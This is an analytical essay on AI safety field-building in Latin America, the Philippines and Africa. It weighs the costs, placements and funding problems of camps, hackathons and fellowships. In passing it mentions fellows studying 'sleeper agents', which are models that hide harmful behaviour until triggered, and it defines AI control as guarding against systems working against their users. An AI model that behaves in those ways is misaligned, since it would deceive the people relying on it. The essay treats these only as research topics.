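Two out of eight is a respectable result, about the same as the share of MATS applicants who reach a work test or an interview, although the programmes define their stages differently. But eight applicants are too few for the effect of a camp to show up in offers. If each had applied once, with the 5.7% chance of an average MATS applicant, the probability of at least one offer would have been about 37%. At that 5.7% rate, Condor would have had to spend about $134,000 on camps for every fellowship offer. Applying to several programmes or being stronger than the average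 applicant would improve the odds, but most of the cost per fellow would still come from the people who never applied.

The six who were building up AI safety locally are the clearest result, because they started the first AI safety groups at their universities.

### Less worried about knowledge, more worried about money

Participants rated the camp 4.71 out of 5 overall. They rated it 4.06 when comparing it with similar programmes for talented students, with seven people choosing a 3. Condor reports those seven as 38.89%, so only 18 people answered that question.

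More interesting is what participants thought was keeping them out of AI safety. Condor asked them before and after the camp.

| Perceived barrier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 | 8 |
| Lack of connections | 11 | 9 |
| Uncertainty about career path | 11 | 8 |
| Funding | 5 | 10 |

Funding went from the least common of these four worries to the most common. A student who hasn't considered working on AI safety has no reason to wonder who funds it. The students probably arrived thinking they didn't know enough, learned what the next steps were, and realised that someone would have to pay for them. If so, the camp worked, and the participants then faced a problem that more teaching could not solve.

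This fits what happens to fellows later, when they are qualified but cannot find a post. It also makes the missing project grants look like a mistake, though perhaps not a big one. Shared among 24 people, $8,000 would have been about $330 each, which might pay for some computing or a trip to a conference but would not support anyone through six months of research.

There are other ways to read the numbers. If participants ticked only their main worries, someone who stopped worrying about knowledge might have ticked funding instead without being more worried about it than before. "Funding" could also mean living costs during an unpaid project, a stipend, a salary, or whether the field as a whole has enough money. A small grant would help with living costs but not with a field-wide shortage.

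The rise in worries about funding could also be chance. Suppose the camp had no effect on them, and people who changed their answers were as likely to drop the worry as to add it. The evidence for a real rise is strongest if only five people changed their answers and all five added the worry. Even then, a result that lopsided in either direction would occur by chance 1 time in 16. If seven people changed their answers, six adding the worry and one dropping it, the probability would be 1 in 8. The fall in worries about knowledge is less likely to be chance, at 1 in 64 in the strongest case. Condor published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell how many people changed their answers. Its percentages also assume 25 respondents, one more than attended.

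The survey also did not measure knowledge or money, and students who worry about funding may later get it. The number of students with career goals related to AI safety rose by 12%, or about three people, but this too reflects only what they intended at the end of an exciting week. To find out whether a lack of money stopped anyone, Condor would have had to ask the same people a year later what they had applied for, what they had turned down and why.

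### Where the people and the organisation went

The later work of a few alumni can be traced. José Pedro Faustino, a student at the University of São Paulo, first heard of AI safety at a Condor camp. He then received a grant to study deep learning and created CondorXL, a deep learning course for other alumni. Dovetail's *Contributors* lists him as a member of Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematical theory of agents and whose leader is based abroad. Two other Brazilian alumni wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour) and started a class on it at FGV.

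Jaco du Toit, from Cape Town, attended the South African camp after a master's degree in computer science. Within three months he was helping to develop evaluations of AI agents under a scheme run by the British institute. He then began a project on early signs of dangerous capabilities and was due to present related work at AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks* at the end of 2025. He describes himself as a machine learning engineer and an independent AI safety researcher. He doesn't count as a placement because no employer seems to have hired him for safety work.

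Du Toit had started an online alignment course two months before the camp, so he was already moving into the field. Faustino's account is stronger evidence of Condor's influence, because he says he first encountered the subject at the camp.

Condor later announced a camp in Singapore for Southeast Asians aged 18 to 25, from 17 to 19 December 2024, and offered to cover all costs, according to its notice, *Condor Global Southeast Asia*. At three days, the camp was less than half as long as the South African one and would leave little time for projects. *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* describes a bootcamp that another provider, ML4Good, held in Singapore nine months later for 14 people from seven countries and territories, so students in the region could also find an introduction to the field without Condor.

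*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher, reports that Condor Camp had wound down by 2026 but gives no reason. The survey warns that a field with one or two funders can collapse when one of them withdraws, and Condor was exposed to that risk. It had asked for $25,000 towards the South African camp on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, and raised $656, according to Medina's page there. Now that Condor's alumni are old enough to have jobs, there is no obvious organisation to trace them.

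Those who stayed in Brazil had few people to work for. impactRIO's director could list only about five Brazilians working full-time on AI safety, while Condor's three camps had probably trained ten times as many. Nobody at impactRIO's university was supervising safety research, and in 2024 the university objected to the group and temporarily stopped supporting it. *1 year update on impactRIO, the first AI safety group in Brazil* reports that 11 members had applied to Condor Camp and five had got in, so Condor was recruiting from a group it had helped to start.

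Some AI safety work in Brazil could employ people. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, a set of adversarial prompts in English and Portuguese, and found that a model's refusal rate can change sharply depending on which minority group a harmful request targets. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* calls the university a growing hub for such work but finds no permanent technical alignment laboratory anywhere in Latin America. A camp that wanted to build local capacity might do better to introduce its students to groups like the one in Goiás, whose members already know Portuguese and have a university's support, than to prepare them all to apply to Berkeley.

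### Carreras con Impacto and longer mentoring

A week may simply be too short. Carreras con Impacto ("careers with impact"), a programme for Latin American students, offers a partial test of this because its best participants get 14 weeks of mentoring at a minimum of 10 hours a week, or at least 140 hours in total. Each student has to finish a product and a report.

Malagon, Alvarado and colleagues (2024), in *Carreras con Impacto*, describe the first round. Students began with online courses on global problems and catastrophic risks, and those who finished could propose a project.

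| Stage | People or projects |
|---|---|
| Applied to the online courses | 1,449 |
| Accepted | 351 |
| Completed (67%) | about 236 |
| Submitted a project proposal | 62 |
| Received mentoring | 10 |

Only three of the ten projects concerned AI. One student tried to replicate research on the inner workings of language models, and another assessed an American scheme for sharing computing power. The third compared the protection of biometric data in Latin America and the European Union, a topic closer to data protection than to most people's idea of AI safety. The other seven projects included work on pandemic detection and a podcast.

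Most mentees (72.7%) said they would not have done their project without the programme. That percentage matches eight out of 11 people, although there were ten projects. The claim is more credible than most of its kind because people can fairly judge whether they would have done a specific project without a mentor and a deadline. However, a funder can't tell from it whether the projects led to anything further.

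The mentees' next steps look much like Condor's results. SMalagon and colleagues mention places on further courses, introductions to other organisations, a planned journal article and a decision to study international law. Two of the three mentees who worked on AI co-founded the AI Safety Initiative Colombia. None of the highlights is a job in AI safety, but the report came out too soon after the first round to expect many such jobs. One reader asked for another report in 6 to 12 months.

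The mentoring probably teaches more than a camp, and a finished replication is better evidence of ability than a week's attendance. But the mentoring had only ten participants, even fewer than the camp's 24. Its cost per mentee is unclear because the $189,000 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Carreras con Impacto Mentorship Program and Online Courses* also paid for courses in Spanish.

Jose Gelvez, the mentee who wrote the project on computing power, appears to be the Jose Gelves who went on to organise a weekend research event in Bogotá in 2026 and described it in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*.

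## Weekend research events in Bogotá and Mexico

Gelves ran the Bogotá part of the Global South AI Safety Hackathon, held from 19 to 21 June 2026. Small teams had 48 hours to write a research report of four to eight pages on technical AI safety, AI security, responsible AI or AI governance. Apart Research, a nonprofit that studies harmful manipulation by AI systems and trains researchers, organised the event with 17 local hubs in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Others took part remotely, and there were 216 submissions in all.

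The weekend is the first stage of Apart's selection process. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025) describes two further stages. Promising teams spend four to six weeks in the "Studio" turning their idea into a proposal, and the best of those teams spend four to six months in a fellowship that aims at a published paper. Apart deliberately admits many people at the start and advances only a few to the end.

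Apart provided the platform, judging, prizes and streamed talks. Local organisers had to find a venue, food, participants and any in-person mentors. Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, the notice for the hub in Da Nang, Vietnam, also offered participants computing credits. The Bogotá hub secured none, so its teams paid for their own. They also used their own mobile data because the venue's internet was unreliable.

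According to *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Electric Sheep and Apart Research's notice for Bengaluru, the judges were supposed to come from AI safety organisations, universities and policy institutions in each region. Hubs helped to recruit them, and Gelves found judges at OpenAI, Google and the United Nations Development Programme, among others, almost all of them Colombian or based in Colombia. Apart then ranked all 216 projects but divided the six winning places by region, with three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. If each region's judges scored only their own region's projects, the global ranking compares scores from different juries, so small differences between hubs mean little.

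Teams could do well without a hub. Four of the six winning teams gave locations outside the 17 hub cities, including one that took part remotely from Cali. Hubs may matter more for meeting people. In a short survey of the Bogotá hub, eight of the nine respondents planned to keep working with people they had met there.

### A selective hub and two open ones

Gelves asked applicants which problem they wanted to work on and how they would begin. He accepted about 60 people for roughly 40 places, expecting some to drop out, and gave priority to those who already knew something about AI safety. The last day was also a national election day, which kept some people away.

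The Mexican hubs were aimed at beginners. Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues (2026), in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, report that most participants came from two partner universities and that none had done AI safety research before. The events were mainly in Spanish, which the organisers think removed a barrier.

| | Bogotá | Mérida and Guadalajara |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 6 weeks | about 3 months |
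| Applied or registered | 179 | 106 |
| Attended | 33 | 65 (44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara, 3 online) |
| Projects submitted | 11 | 19 |
| Projects in the global top 20% | 6 | 1 |
| Winning projects | 2, with $1,000 each | 0 |
| Honourable mentions | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost | about $3,430 | about $2,300 |
| Cost per person attending | $104 | $35 |

Mexico was cheaper mainly because universities and a state innovation centre lent rooms. In Bogotá, Gelves rented a house where participants from other cities could also sleep. Food was the largest expense there. Apart contributed about $3,030 of the total.

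Neither figure includes the organisers' time, because they were volunteers. The Mexican hubs list 6 organisers, 12 speakers, 12 judges, 6 mentors and 6 volunteers, which makes 42 roles for 65 participants, although at least one person had two roles. Paying Gelves $15 an hour for 20 hours a week over the six weeks before the event would have added $1,800 and raised the cost in Bogotá to about $158 per person.

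Bogotá's results were very good. An average hub with 11 projects would have had about two in the top fifth. One of Bogotá's two winning teams compiled a dataset of attacks by armed groups in Colombia using modified commercial drones, and the other studied which steps in a model's reasoning anchor social bias. Gelves says his extra question predicts the quality of submissions better than credentials do. He may be right, but he never saw what the rejected applicants would have submitted, and 11 projects are too few to test the claim.

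The 19 Mexican projects did worse than average, with one in the top fifth and four in the top half. An average group of that size would have about four in the top fifth and nine or ten in the top half. Gelves's table lists only 14 projects from the two cities, probably because some teams gave a different location. The result is unsurprising for beginners. Many arrived wanting to build a product, and mentors who noticed this during a three-hour rehearsal on the first day steered them towards a research question. Apart also chose one Mexican project for its fellowship, on how a middle power could protect its sovereignty over AI.

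### Fourteen people who want to change careers

Apart surveyed participants afterwards, and 16 people from the Bogotá hub answered. Fourteen said they were actively trying to move into AI safety, and another already worked in it. Gelves advises taking this "with a pinch of salt".

The 14 who said they were "actively trying" are 42% of the 33 who came, and those who left early were probably less likely to answer. "Actively trying" could mean applying for jobs or just signing up for a course. Some of the 14 must have been trying already, because Gelves favoured applicants who had engaged with the field. Two of the 13 people who answered a survey before the event had published AI safety work. Gelves reports the 13's experience but not their career plans, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 14.

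Nine of the 16 respondents said they were continuing their project or starting related work, and five more planned to do so "when resources allow".

Gelves published his account a month after the event. By then he had organised a reunion picnic, met participants individually, posted openings in a WhatsApp group and encouraged people to take courses and attend conferences. Apart had not yet decided which teams would continue. One of the speakers was discussing a research group on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users. Seven weeks after the event in Mexico, its organisers reported the fellowship place and interest from three research centres and the government of Jalisco. Neither account mentions anyone being hired for safety work or paid to continue a project locally.

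It was too early to expect jobs, but Apart's longer record gives some idea of how many to expect. JaimeRV reports that by November 2025 Apart had more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, 105 fellows and 30 placements. That is about 0.6% of participants, or 29% of fellows if every placement was a fellow. The first percentage is a harsh measure of the training, since many people come to a hackathon out of curiosity, but it is the relevant one for a funder of hubs. At that rate, five hubs the size of Bogotá's would produce one placement.

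The true number could be higher. Apart admits that it had tracked little about people at local sites, and organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech had reported several career changes to it. Bogotá also selected its participants more carefully than most hackathons do. But the later stages don't seem to have grown with the first one. Apart Research's *About* gives October 2026 totals of more than 8,700 participants and "100+" fellows. The rounded figure could include some new fellows, but probably not a large increase.

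### Volunteers, AI agents and the missing salary

Gelves is a political scientist with a full-time job, and he had never attended a hackathon before he organised one. AI agents did much of the administration. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rebuild the website of AI Safety Colombia in two languages. Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, found WhatsApp groups for Colombian technology communities and drafted a message for each. Automated emails went to about 50 professors. This outreach and posts on LinkedIn brought more than 3,000 people to the website. The AI tools cost about $330. Advertisements on LinkedIn cost about $180 and produced one application.

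The agents let one inexperienced person do most of the preparation in six weeks. They were less useful during the event, where a volunteer's AI-generated talk on governance was poorly received. They also could not replace the hours Gelves spent talking to participants afterwards, on his own evenings and weekends.

He concludes that the limit was the organiser's time, not talent or money. Money also mattered, because he lacks a salary for the work and says he would consider doing it full-time if someone funded it. He asks for that salary in the same post, which gives him a reason to see the problem this way, but the facts he reports support him. Five of the 16 respondents were waiting for resources, and nobody had the job of finding any.

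Apart has a similar difficulty on a larger scale. It had about four full-time staff in November 2025 and said it was at capacity. It asked donors for about $90,000 to employ another research project manager for 2026, so it could accept more people from the hackathons into the later stages. The same money would pay for 26 hubs like Bogotá's, but those hubs would send more people to stages that are already full.

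By October 2026, Apart Research listed eight staff, including a hackathon coordinator and a fellowship lead. The fellowship lead, Eitán Sprejer, had experience of building a local group as the founder of AI Safety Argentina. Another employee, Jaco du Toit, attended Condor's camp in South Africa and is now an evaluations engineer at Apart. He counts as a placement because the job is paid technical safety work. He got it up to two years after the camp, and a survey after 6 or 12 months would have missed it.

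### Are field-builders really scarce?

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek argues that people to run such programmes are among the hardest to hire. She says a field-builder has to know the field well enough to judge which people it will need and which organisations deserve support. The obvious candidates are students who organise university AI safety groups, but most of them want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs pay better. Openings for generalists seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom satisfy the employer, though her evidence for this is anecdotal. Few programmes train generalists, either.

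Żurek also wrote that there are "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, except among organisers in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. When a reader doubted this, she replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because no community brings them together and their job titles rarely include the word "field-builder".

A second reader was not persuaded. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, is over 130 years old and has chapters in every state. Labour, religious, public health and voter registration movements also employ what this reader estimated to be tens of thousands of organisers, many of whom are on LinkedIn. The reader suggested that people in AI safety may be content with the people they already know, and that if so, they should stop claiming that other organisers don't exist.

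The critics seem right about the skill of organising. Gelves had no technical training, but he recruited well-known speakers, filled a house and ran one of the most successful hubs. He had, though, done a mentored project on AI governance, and he got weekly advice from someone more experienced. A trade union organiser with the same advice might have done as well, and might have been better at keeping people involved afterwards. But she would probably struggle to tell which of 11 projects deserved another six months of a researcher's time.

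An organisation with several employees can divide these tasks between an experienced organiser and someone who knows AI safety. A group with one employee or none needs one person who can do both, and such people are bound to be rare. Some of the shortage may therefore come from how small the organisations are. Żurek's career suggests how much training an outsider would need. She came from organising in effective altruism and needed a six-month fellowship in California to move into AI safety. AI safety groups could test the critics' claim by hiring a few organisers from other movements and giving them a similar amount of time to learn.

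In Bogotá, the first problem was that there was no post to fill, although Gelves was available. He had also tried and failed to find an experienced co-director, so paying him a salary would solve only part of the problem.

### Arkose and the problem of short funding

Arkose was a field-building nonprofit that encouraged experienced machine learning professionals to work on technical AI safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-to-one calls with 311 of them. It found 179 of these by writing to people who had published papers at the leading machine learning conferences. The research fellowships lack supervisors, and professionals like these could eventually become supervisors. Arkose then closed because it had run out of money.

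Its main result was that 78% of respondents said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% of the 311 people called gave feedback, so the 78% represents about 126 people, or 41% of everyone called. Respondents answered immediately after the call, before their involvement had much time to change, so the figure measures what they expected to do.

An experienced researcher may need a year or two to change direction, finish existing projects and find a new employer. The researchers Arkose called in the spring of 2025 had only a few months before it closed. A reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or publications, but the closing announcement includes neither. The number of these people now doing safety work could be anywhere from almost none to dozens.

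Outsiders also can't judge Arkose's work by its closure. Over the previous year, Arkose had applied to all the major funders of AI safety field-building and several minor ones, and usually received little or no explanation for their decisions. It guessed that funders feared clumsy outreach might put senior people off, but they may instead have thought the calls ineffective or lacked time to examine them closely. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack capacity. She also thinks well over half of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, so funding refused there is hard to replace elsewhere.

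A training organisation that relies on one grant after another has to ask for more money before its graduates have had time to find jobs. It therefore offers funders what it can measure by then, such as attendance, satisfaction and career plans. If the funder refuses, the staff who know the graduates leave, and nobody does the follow-up that could have shown whether the refusal was a mistake.

A funder could avoid this by budgeting for a tracer study in the original grant and paying someone other than the trainer to do it. The study need not be expensive. Looking up 311 people online at 15 minutes each would take about 78 hours, or two weeks of one person's time, if someone still had the list and permission to use it.

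## WhiteBox Research in Manila: local training and graduates who leave

A camp or a hackathon is too short to teach someone to do research. WhiteBox Research tried to teach it through a five-month, part-time fellowship in Manila, so that students could start without moving to Berkeley or London. The fellowship specialised in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Clark Urzo, Brian Tan and Kriz Tahimic started the organisation in August 2023.

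In its first funding request, WhiteBox Research argued that a specialised group might do better work for less money than programmes that cover many topics. Interpretability suits beginners because they can run an experiment on a small model and quickly see whether an idea was wrong. Manila had an English-speaking population, relaxed visa rules and cheap housing, with furnished one-bedroom flats at $250 to $400 a month. The founders hoped the city would eventually attract foreign researchers who could not afford London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

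These are good reasons to train people in Manila, but they don't show that anyone there would hire the graduates. Neither of WhiteBox's two funding requests mentions a Philippine employer that wanted interpretability researchers.

### The first cohort

WhiteBox accepted 13 of the 53 people who applied for its first cohort. Applicants began with essays about alignment and Bongard problems, which are puzzles about finding the rule that separates two sets of pictures. The next stages were programming problems that were tricky even with GPT-4's help, and an unstructured interview. Those accepted were 21 on average and included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics.

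WhiteBox deliberately favoured promising applicants over experienced ones, and rejected some who knew more about machine learning than those it accepted. This probably made quick placements less likely. The staff had to teach prerequisites that students on more advanced courses are expected to know, and planned to leave much of the interpretability material until the research phase. A 21-year-old student is also less likely than a working engineer to be free for a full-time job the following year.

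Training ran from 24 February to 11 May 2024, mainly in eight-hour sessions on Saturdays, and research ran from June to the end of August. At 10 to 15 hours a week, a fellow who completed both phases would have spent about 240 to 360 hours on the programme. Twelve weeks at MATS would be about 480 hours if fellows work 40 hours a week. WhiteBox paid each person who finished 10,000 pesos (about $178), or between 50 and 75 cents an hour. Its fellows therefore needed another means of support.

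Ten of the 13 continued to the research phase. WhiteBox Research gives their projects in its second funding request, from mid-2024:

- six worked alone on problems from a list of 200 open questions by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher;
- two worked together on "sleeper agents", models with harmful behaviour that stays hidden until something triggers it;
- two interned on an Apart Research project that evaluates whether models could help cause catastrophic cyberattacks.

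Renan Araujo, who directed $12,000 to WhiteBox through Manifund, had expected its main difficulty to be finding experienced mentors. WhiteBox found three for its ten fellows, whereas MATS has nearly one mentor per fellow. It asked mentors to meet one or two fellows online for about 45 minutes a week, or about ten hours over the summer. The staff had to provide the rest of the guidance while still learning the subject themselves, and the original plan set aside a fifth of their time for this. Tahimic, one of the two people due to advise fellows, left because of health problems before the research phase began.

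The fellowship was much cheaper than MATS. WhiteBox raised $72,490 in late 2023 and expected it to last until about August 2024. That works out to about $5,600 for each person admitted, or $7,200 for each one who reached the research phase. The true cost per person was somewhat higher, because a later grant also paid for part of the cohort.

The early results were encouraging. Four fellows, with advice from Kyle Reynoso, who taught at WhiteBox, came third in an Apart hackathon with a test of whether models refuse to answer dangerous questions. A fifth fellow, Ivan Enclonar, won another Apart hackathon in a team with Reynoso and Lexley Villasis. Apart invited all five fellows to join its research fellowship. Before the training, the average participant was "neutral" about becoming an AI safety researcher, and afterwards it was among their top three career plans. This change makes it fairly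 likely that at least some of the five would not have entered the hackathons without WhiteBox.

But all this happened before the cohort finished. An invitation to Apart is also an offer of more training, so none of the five counts as a placement on this evidence.

### Forecasts that nobody can easily score

WhiteBox published probabilities that it would reach its goals, which is unusual for a small training organisation. Each probability is the average of three people's forecasts. The probabilities for 2025 are conditional on WhiteBox having met the corresponding goal for 2024, so the probability of meeting both is the product of the two.

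| Goal | 2024 | January to May 2025 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems solved or substantially advanced | At least 4 by September (54%) | At least 8 more (55%) | 30% |
| Fellows accepted for a research fellowship, role or grant, at least half-time | At least 1 (75%) | At least 2 more (65%) | 49% |
| Fellows spending 10 hours a week on study or projects in the field | At least 4 (79%) | At least 4 more (89%) | 70% |

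Based on these numbers, WhiteBox should have expected to meet about two of its three goals for 2024. The last column is less optimistic than the individual forecasts. WhiteBox thought it slightly more likely than not that it would miss at least one of its two targets for getting fellows into further programmes or work.

"Substantial progress" on an open problem meant work at least as rigorous as an existing study of GPT-2, an early language model, that traced the model's use of the word "an" to a single neuron. During the training phase, a group of participants had already replicated that study and used its methods to look for the parts of a model that determine whether it outputs "has" or "have".

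WhiteBox's goal for getting participants into further programmes became easier over time. In 2023, it wanted to produce at least three people who could do serious interpretability research by the end of a nine-month grant, for example by becoming MATS fellows in 2024. By the spring of 2024, it wanted one person in a full-time fellowship by the end of the year. A few months later, a half-time fellowship, role or grant was enough. The founders may have become more realistic about what 21-year-olds could achieve in a few months. Still, comparing the final result only with the last version of the goal would give too favourable an impression.

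WhiteBox first gave this goal a 52% chance and raised it to 75% in July 2024, after Apart's invitations. The new forecast depended largely on whether any of the five would spend at least half their time at Apart before the end of December.

In his final reports on two Manifund grants, Tan describes how WhiteBox spent the money and links to a separate retrospective for the outcomes. The reports don't cover how many problems the fellows solved or where anyone went next, so readers can't use them to score the forecasts.

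Even with those numbers, scoring the forecasts would require judgement. WhiteBox based all six on receiving full funding for its second cohort. It had asked for $136,240 and named $86,400 as the lower amount it could work with. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, approved $93,200 in September 2024. Tan called this enough for the "lower amount" version of the plan. A strict judge could therefore cancel every forecast because the condition wasn't met, while a lenient one could count them all because the second cohort had enough money to run.

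WhiteBox's forecast that at least one fellow would be "counterfactually accepted" somewhere is also hard to check, because someone would have to estimate how an olympiad medallist would have done without the fellowship. With only 13 fellows, it would be more informative to list each one by name or number, with what they were doing before and a year later, and let readers judge whether the fellowship made a difference.

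### The second cohort and the people who can be traced

Tan's final report mentions progress in the second cohort, so it did begin. WhiteBox had wanted at least 12 people to complete the training phase and 10 to complete the research. Tan doesn't report how many did, and it is unclear whether WhiteBox still operates.

For the following round, from June 2025, WhiteBox hoped to admit people from all over Southeast Asia and perhaps fly them to Manila for a full-time bootcamp. According to a later biography in the notice for AI Safety Diliman's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, Reynoso mentored fellows in the Philippines and elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region. So WhiteBox probably taught some people from other countries, though the biography doesn't show that the bootcamp took place.

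WhiteBox depended heavily on the Long-Term Future Fund. Its second request on Manifund raised $2,005 from 14 donations, about 2% of what the Long-Term Future Fund provided. Meta Charity Funders had rejected an application, and another network of donors had shown no interest. If the fund had also refused, WhiteBox would have had to shrink the programme or reconsider it.

Reynoso's career is easier to follow than the fellows'. He graduated in computer science from the University of the Philippines Diliman in 2023 and joined WhiteBox part-time in February 2024, while working as a machine learning engineer for an Australian start-up. He became WhiteBox's learning director and then a research fellow at Pivotal in London. He later returned to speak at the AI Safety Diliman event, which had three speakers and 25 attendees.

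He was an employee of WhiteBox, not a graduate, so his case isn't evidence that its fellows leave. It is also unclear from the event notice whether he moved there, took part remotely, or still lives in the Philippines. The usual worry about such programmes is that their best people go abroad and don't come back. Some of WhiteBox's fellows may have done so, but its Manifund pages contain no evidence that they left or that they stayed.

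AI Safety Diliman is a newer group at Reynoso's old university that trains people early in their careers for research or governance. Its president, Lexley Villasis, won the hackathon with Reynoso and Enclonar and was outreach director of Condor's camp in Singapore. The two Manila groups share people, but there is no sign that one grew out of the other. AI Safety Diliman has its own support from Kairos, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity, receives and manages money for it as its fiscal sponsor.

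AI Safety Diliman planned to present the work of its first governance cohort in Quezon City on 24 May 2026. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026), published three days earlier, describes three projects. One tested how language models answer questions about the impeachment of Sara Duterte, the country's vice-president, and whether the answers change with the wording or language of the question. Another held workshops with employees in outsourcing, a large Philippine industry, about how AI was changing their targets and how closely employers monitored them. The third examined how countries that import AI could turn general safety principles into enforceable law.

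These projects have more obvious Philippine users than WhiteBox's did. An election authority might want to know how chatbots answer political questions, and legislators could use the legal research. Manila Bulletin said policymakers were expected at the event, but it didn't mention any public body that had agreed to use the results or pay for more work. If the researchers stop when the programme ends, the next version of each chatbot will go untested.

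### Should they stay?

Some people would say a programme in Manila should hope its graduates get fellowships in London. A dangerous AI system could harm people everywhere, so research that makes such systems safer benefits Filipinos wherever it happens. Suppose a researcher achieves twice as much in London because she has an experienced supervisor, more computing power and colleagues working on the same problem. Persuading her to stay in Manila would halve her contribution to global safety, which would be worse for Filipinos as well as everyone else. She would probably also earn less in Manila, and where she works is her decision.

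Others would start with the needs of the Philippines. AI Safety Diliman points out that the country doesn't control how companies train the systems it imports but must deal with the consequences, such as biased hiring algorithms and fake videos during elections. It says nobody has systematically worked out which risks matter most there. A laboratory in London has little reason to do that work, and a Filipino who moves there to study the inner workings of models won't be doing it either.

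WhiteBox's founders took a middle position in a reply to a comment on Manifund. They agreed that visiting Berkeley was valuable for people who could afford it, but they wanted AI safety hubs in more regions because many potential researchers in Southeast Asia could not easily visit or move to Berkeley. This is a good argument for offering training in Manila, but it does not settle whether a graduate who wins a place abroad should accept it.

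How much the Philippines loses when a graduate emigrates depends a lot on what work she would do. An explanation of how a model chooses between "has" and "have" is equally useful whether it is written in London or Manila, so the country loses little when an interpretability researcher continues the same research abroad. But investigating a Filipino company's hiring software requires access to the company, knowledge of local labour law and probably Tagalog. Someone could do parts of this remotely, but a regulator would usually want a person who can visit the office and appear at a hearing. Emigration is therefore a bigger concern for governance programmes like AI Safety Diliman's than for WhiteBox's.

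One could object that interpretability researchers can move into other work. Two of WhiteBox's ten were already working on evaluations, and a Philippine regulator that wanted to test models would find few better candidates. If the country has only ten such people and five leave, the regulator would have half as many to recruit from.

This objection is fair if the regulator would hire them. If it would not, the Philippines loses a possible future evaluator when a graduate leaves, but a graduate who stays takes some other job in the meantime. While teaching at WhiteBox, Reynoso worked for a company that used AI to check whether marketing complies with the rules. The job was roughly in the Philippines' time zone, but it was not AI safety work for the Philippines. For many graduates, the realistic choice is between safety work abroad and ordinary software work at home.

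However, people with ordinary jobs can still teach in the evenings, and local organisations often start that way. WhiteBox had so few staff that it had to redistribute the work when Tahimic left. A group of 100 could lose a few members more easily. The first people to emigrate from a small community may therefore harm it more than later ones, and they are likely to be its most able teachers.

### What happened when Filipino nurses could leave

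Emigration could also increase the number of trained people at home. If more people study a subject because it might get them a job abroad, and most of them never leave, the country can end up with more skilled workers. The Philippines is one of the best tests of this idea because it has long trained nurses who go to work abroad.

Abarcar and Theoharides (2024), in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*, studied what happened when the United States changed the number of visas available to foreign nurses. They combined records of Filipinos who left to work abroad with data on Philippine colleges and universities. The visa changes altered the chance of emigrating without directly changing conditions in Philippine hospitals, which helps separate the effect of emigration prospects from other reasons nursing might have become more popular, such as higher pay at home.

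When American demand for nurses rose, many more students in the Philippines enrolled in nursing and graduated, and colleges opened more places. For each nurse who emigrated, nine additional nurses obtained a licence, so the country had a net gain of about eight.

Abarcar and Theoharides also found that a smaller share of candidates passed the licensing examination, so the quality of the average student or course probably fell. Many of the new nursing students would otherwise have taken another degree, so other professions lost some of the people nursing gained, although the students who switched were more likely to graduate than if they hadn't. The study shows that the Philippines gained licensed nurses, but hospitals still needed money to employ them.

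If *a* additional people qualify for each person who leaves, the number of qualified people at home changes by *a* − 1 per emigrant, so emigration increases the number when *a* is greater than one. In the nursing study, *a* was nine. For WhiteBox, it was probably close to zero in the short run, because the number of places depended on a grant. If news of Reynoso's place at Pivotal had doubled applications from 53 to 106, WhiteBox could have chosen stronger applicants, but it would still have had room for about 13.

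Nursing colleges could expand because many were private and charged fees, which students and their families paid in the hope of a salary abroad. WhiteBox charges nothing and pays its fellows, so donors must fund each additional fellow. At $7,200 for each person who reaches the research phase, nine more would cost about $65,000.

The foreign market for nurses was also much larger. American hospitals could hire thousands of them, so an ordinary student had a reasonable chance of a job there. AI safety organisations worldwide probably add only a few hundred posts a year, many of them senior. A sensible Filipino family would hesitate to pay for a degree with such poor odds. The well-publicised success of a few fellows might persuade people to study on their own, which costs little because much of the material is free online. Nobody has measured whether it does.

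AI safety also has no equivalent of a nursing licence. A hospital in Texas that has never heard of a college in Cebu can check whether its graduate passed the required examinations, but a hiring manager at an AI laboratory relies on references, work trials and published research. Without such a licence, a new school struggles to show that its graduates are competent, and therefore to attract students willing to pay.

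The last difference is in the work available to those who stay. Every Philippine province has hospitals and clinics that use nurses, even if they cannot afford as many as they need. A student who trained to work in Texas but didn't get a visa could do much the same work at home. An interpretability researcher who doesn't get into MATS has no such alternative, so even if the prospect of emigrating led many more Filipinos to study the subject, most of them would probably end up in other jobs.

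AI safety therefore lacks the main conditions that allowed nursing to gain from emigration. A funder could partly make up for this by paying to replace people who leave Manila for foreign fellowships. Training a successor through a programme like WhiteBox's would cost about $7,200, roughly a quarter of what MATS spends on a fellow's stipend and computing. The person who left could mentor the successor for 45 minutes a week, which is all WhiteBox asked of its mentors. This would keep the number of trained people from falling, but the successor would be looking for work in the same small market.

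## Cape Town and Nairobi: training inside local research groups

WhiteBox trained people in Manila, who then had to find employers themselves. Two groups in Africa do research as well as training, so they can employ at least a few of the people they train. AI Safety South Africa, a nonprofit in Cape Town, runs courses and a research fellowship and does research on evaluations. The ILINA Program in Nairobi gives young Africans paid research positions, mostly in AI governance. If a lack of jobs holds graduates back elsewhere, these groups should do better, but only for as many people as they can pay.

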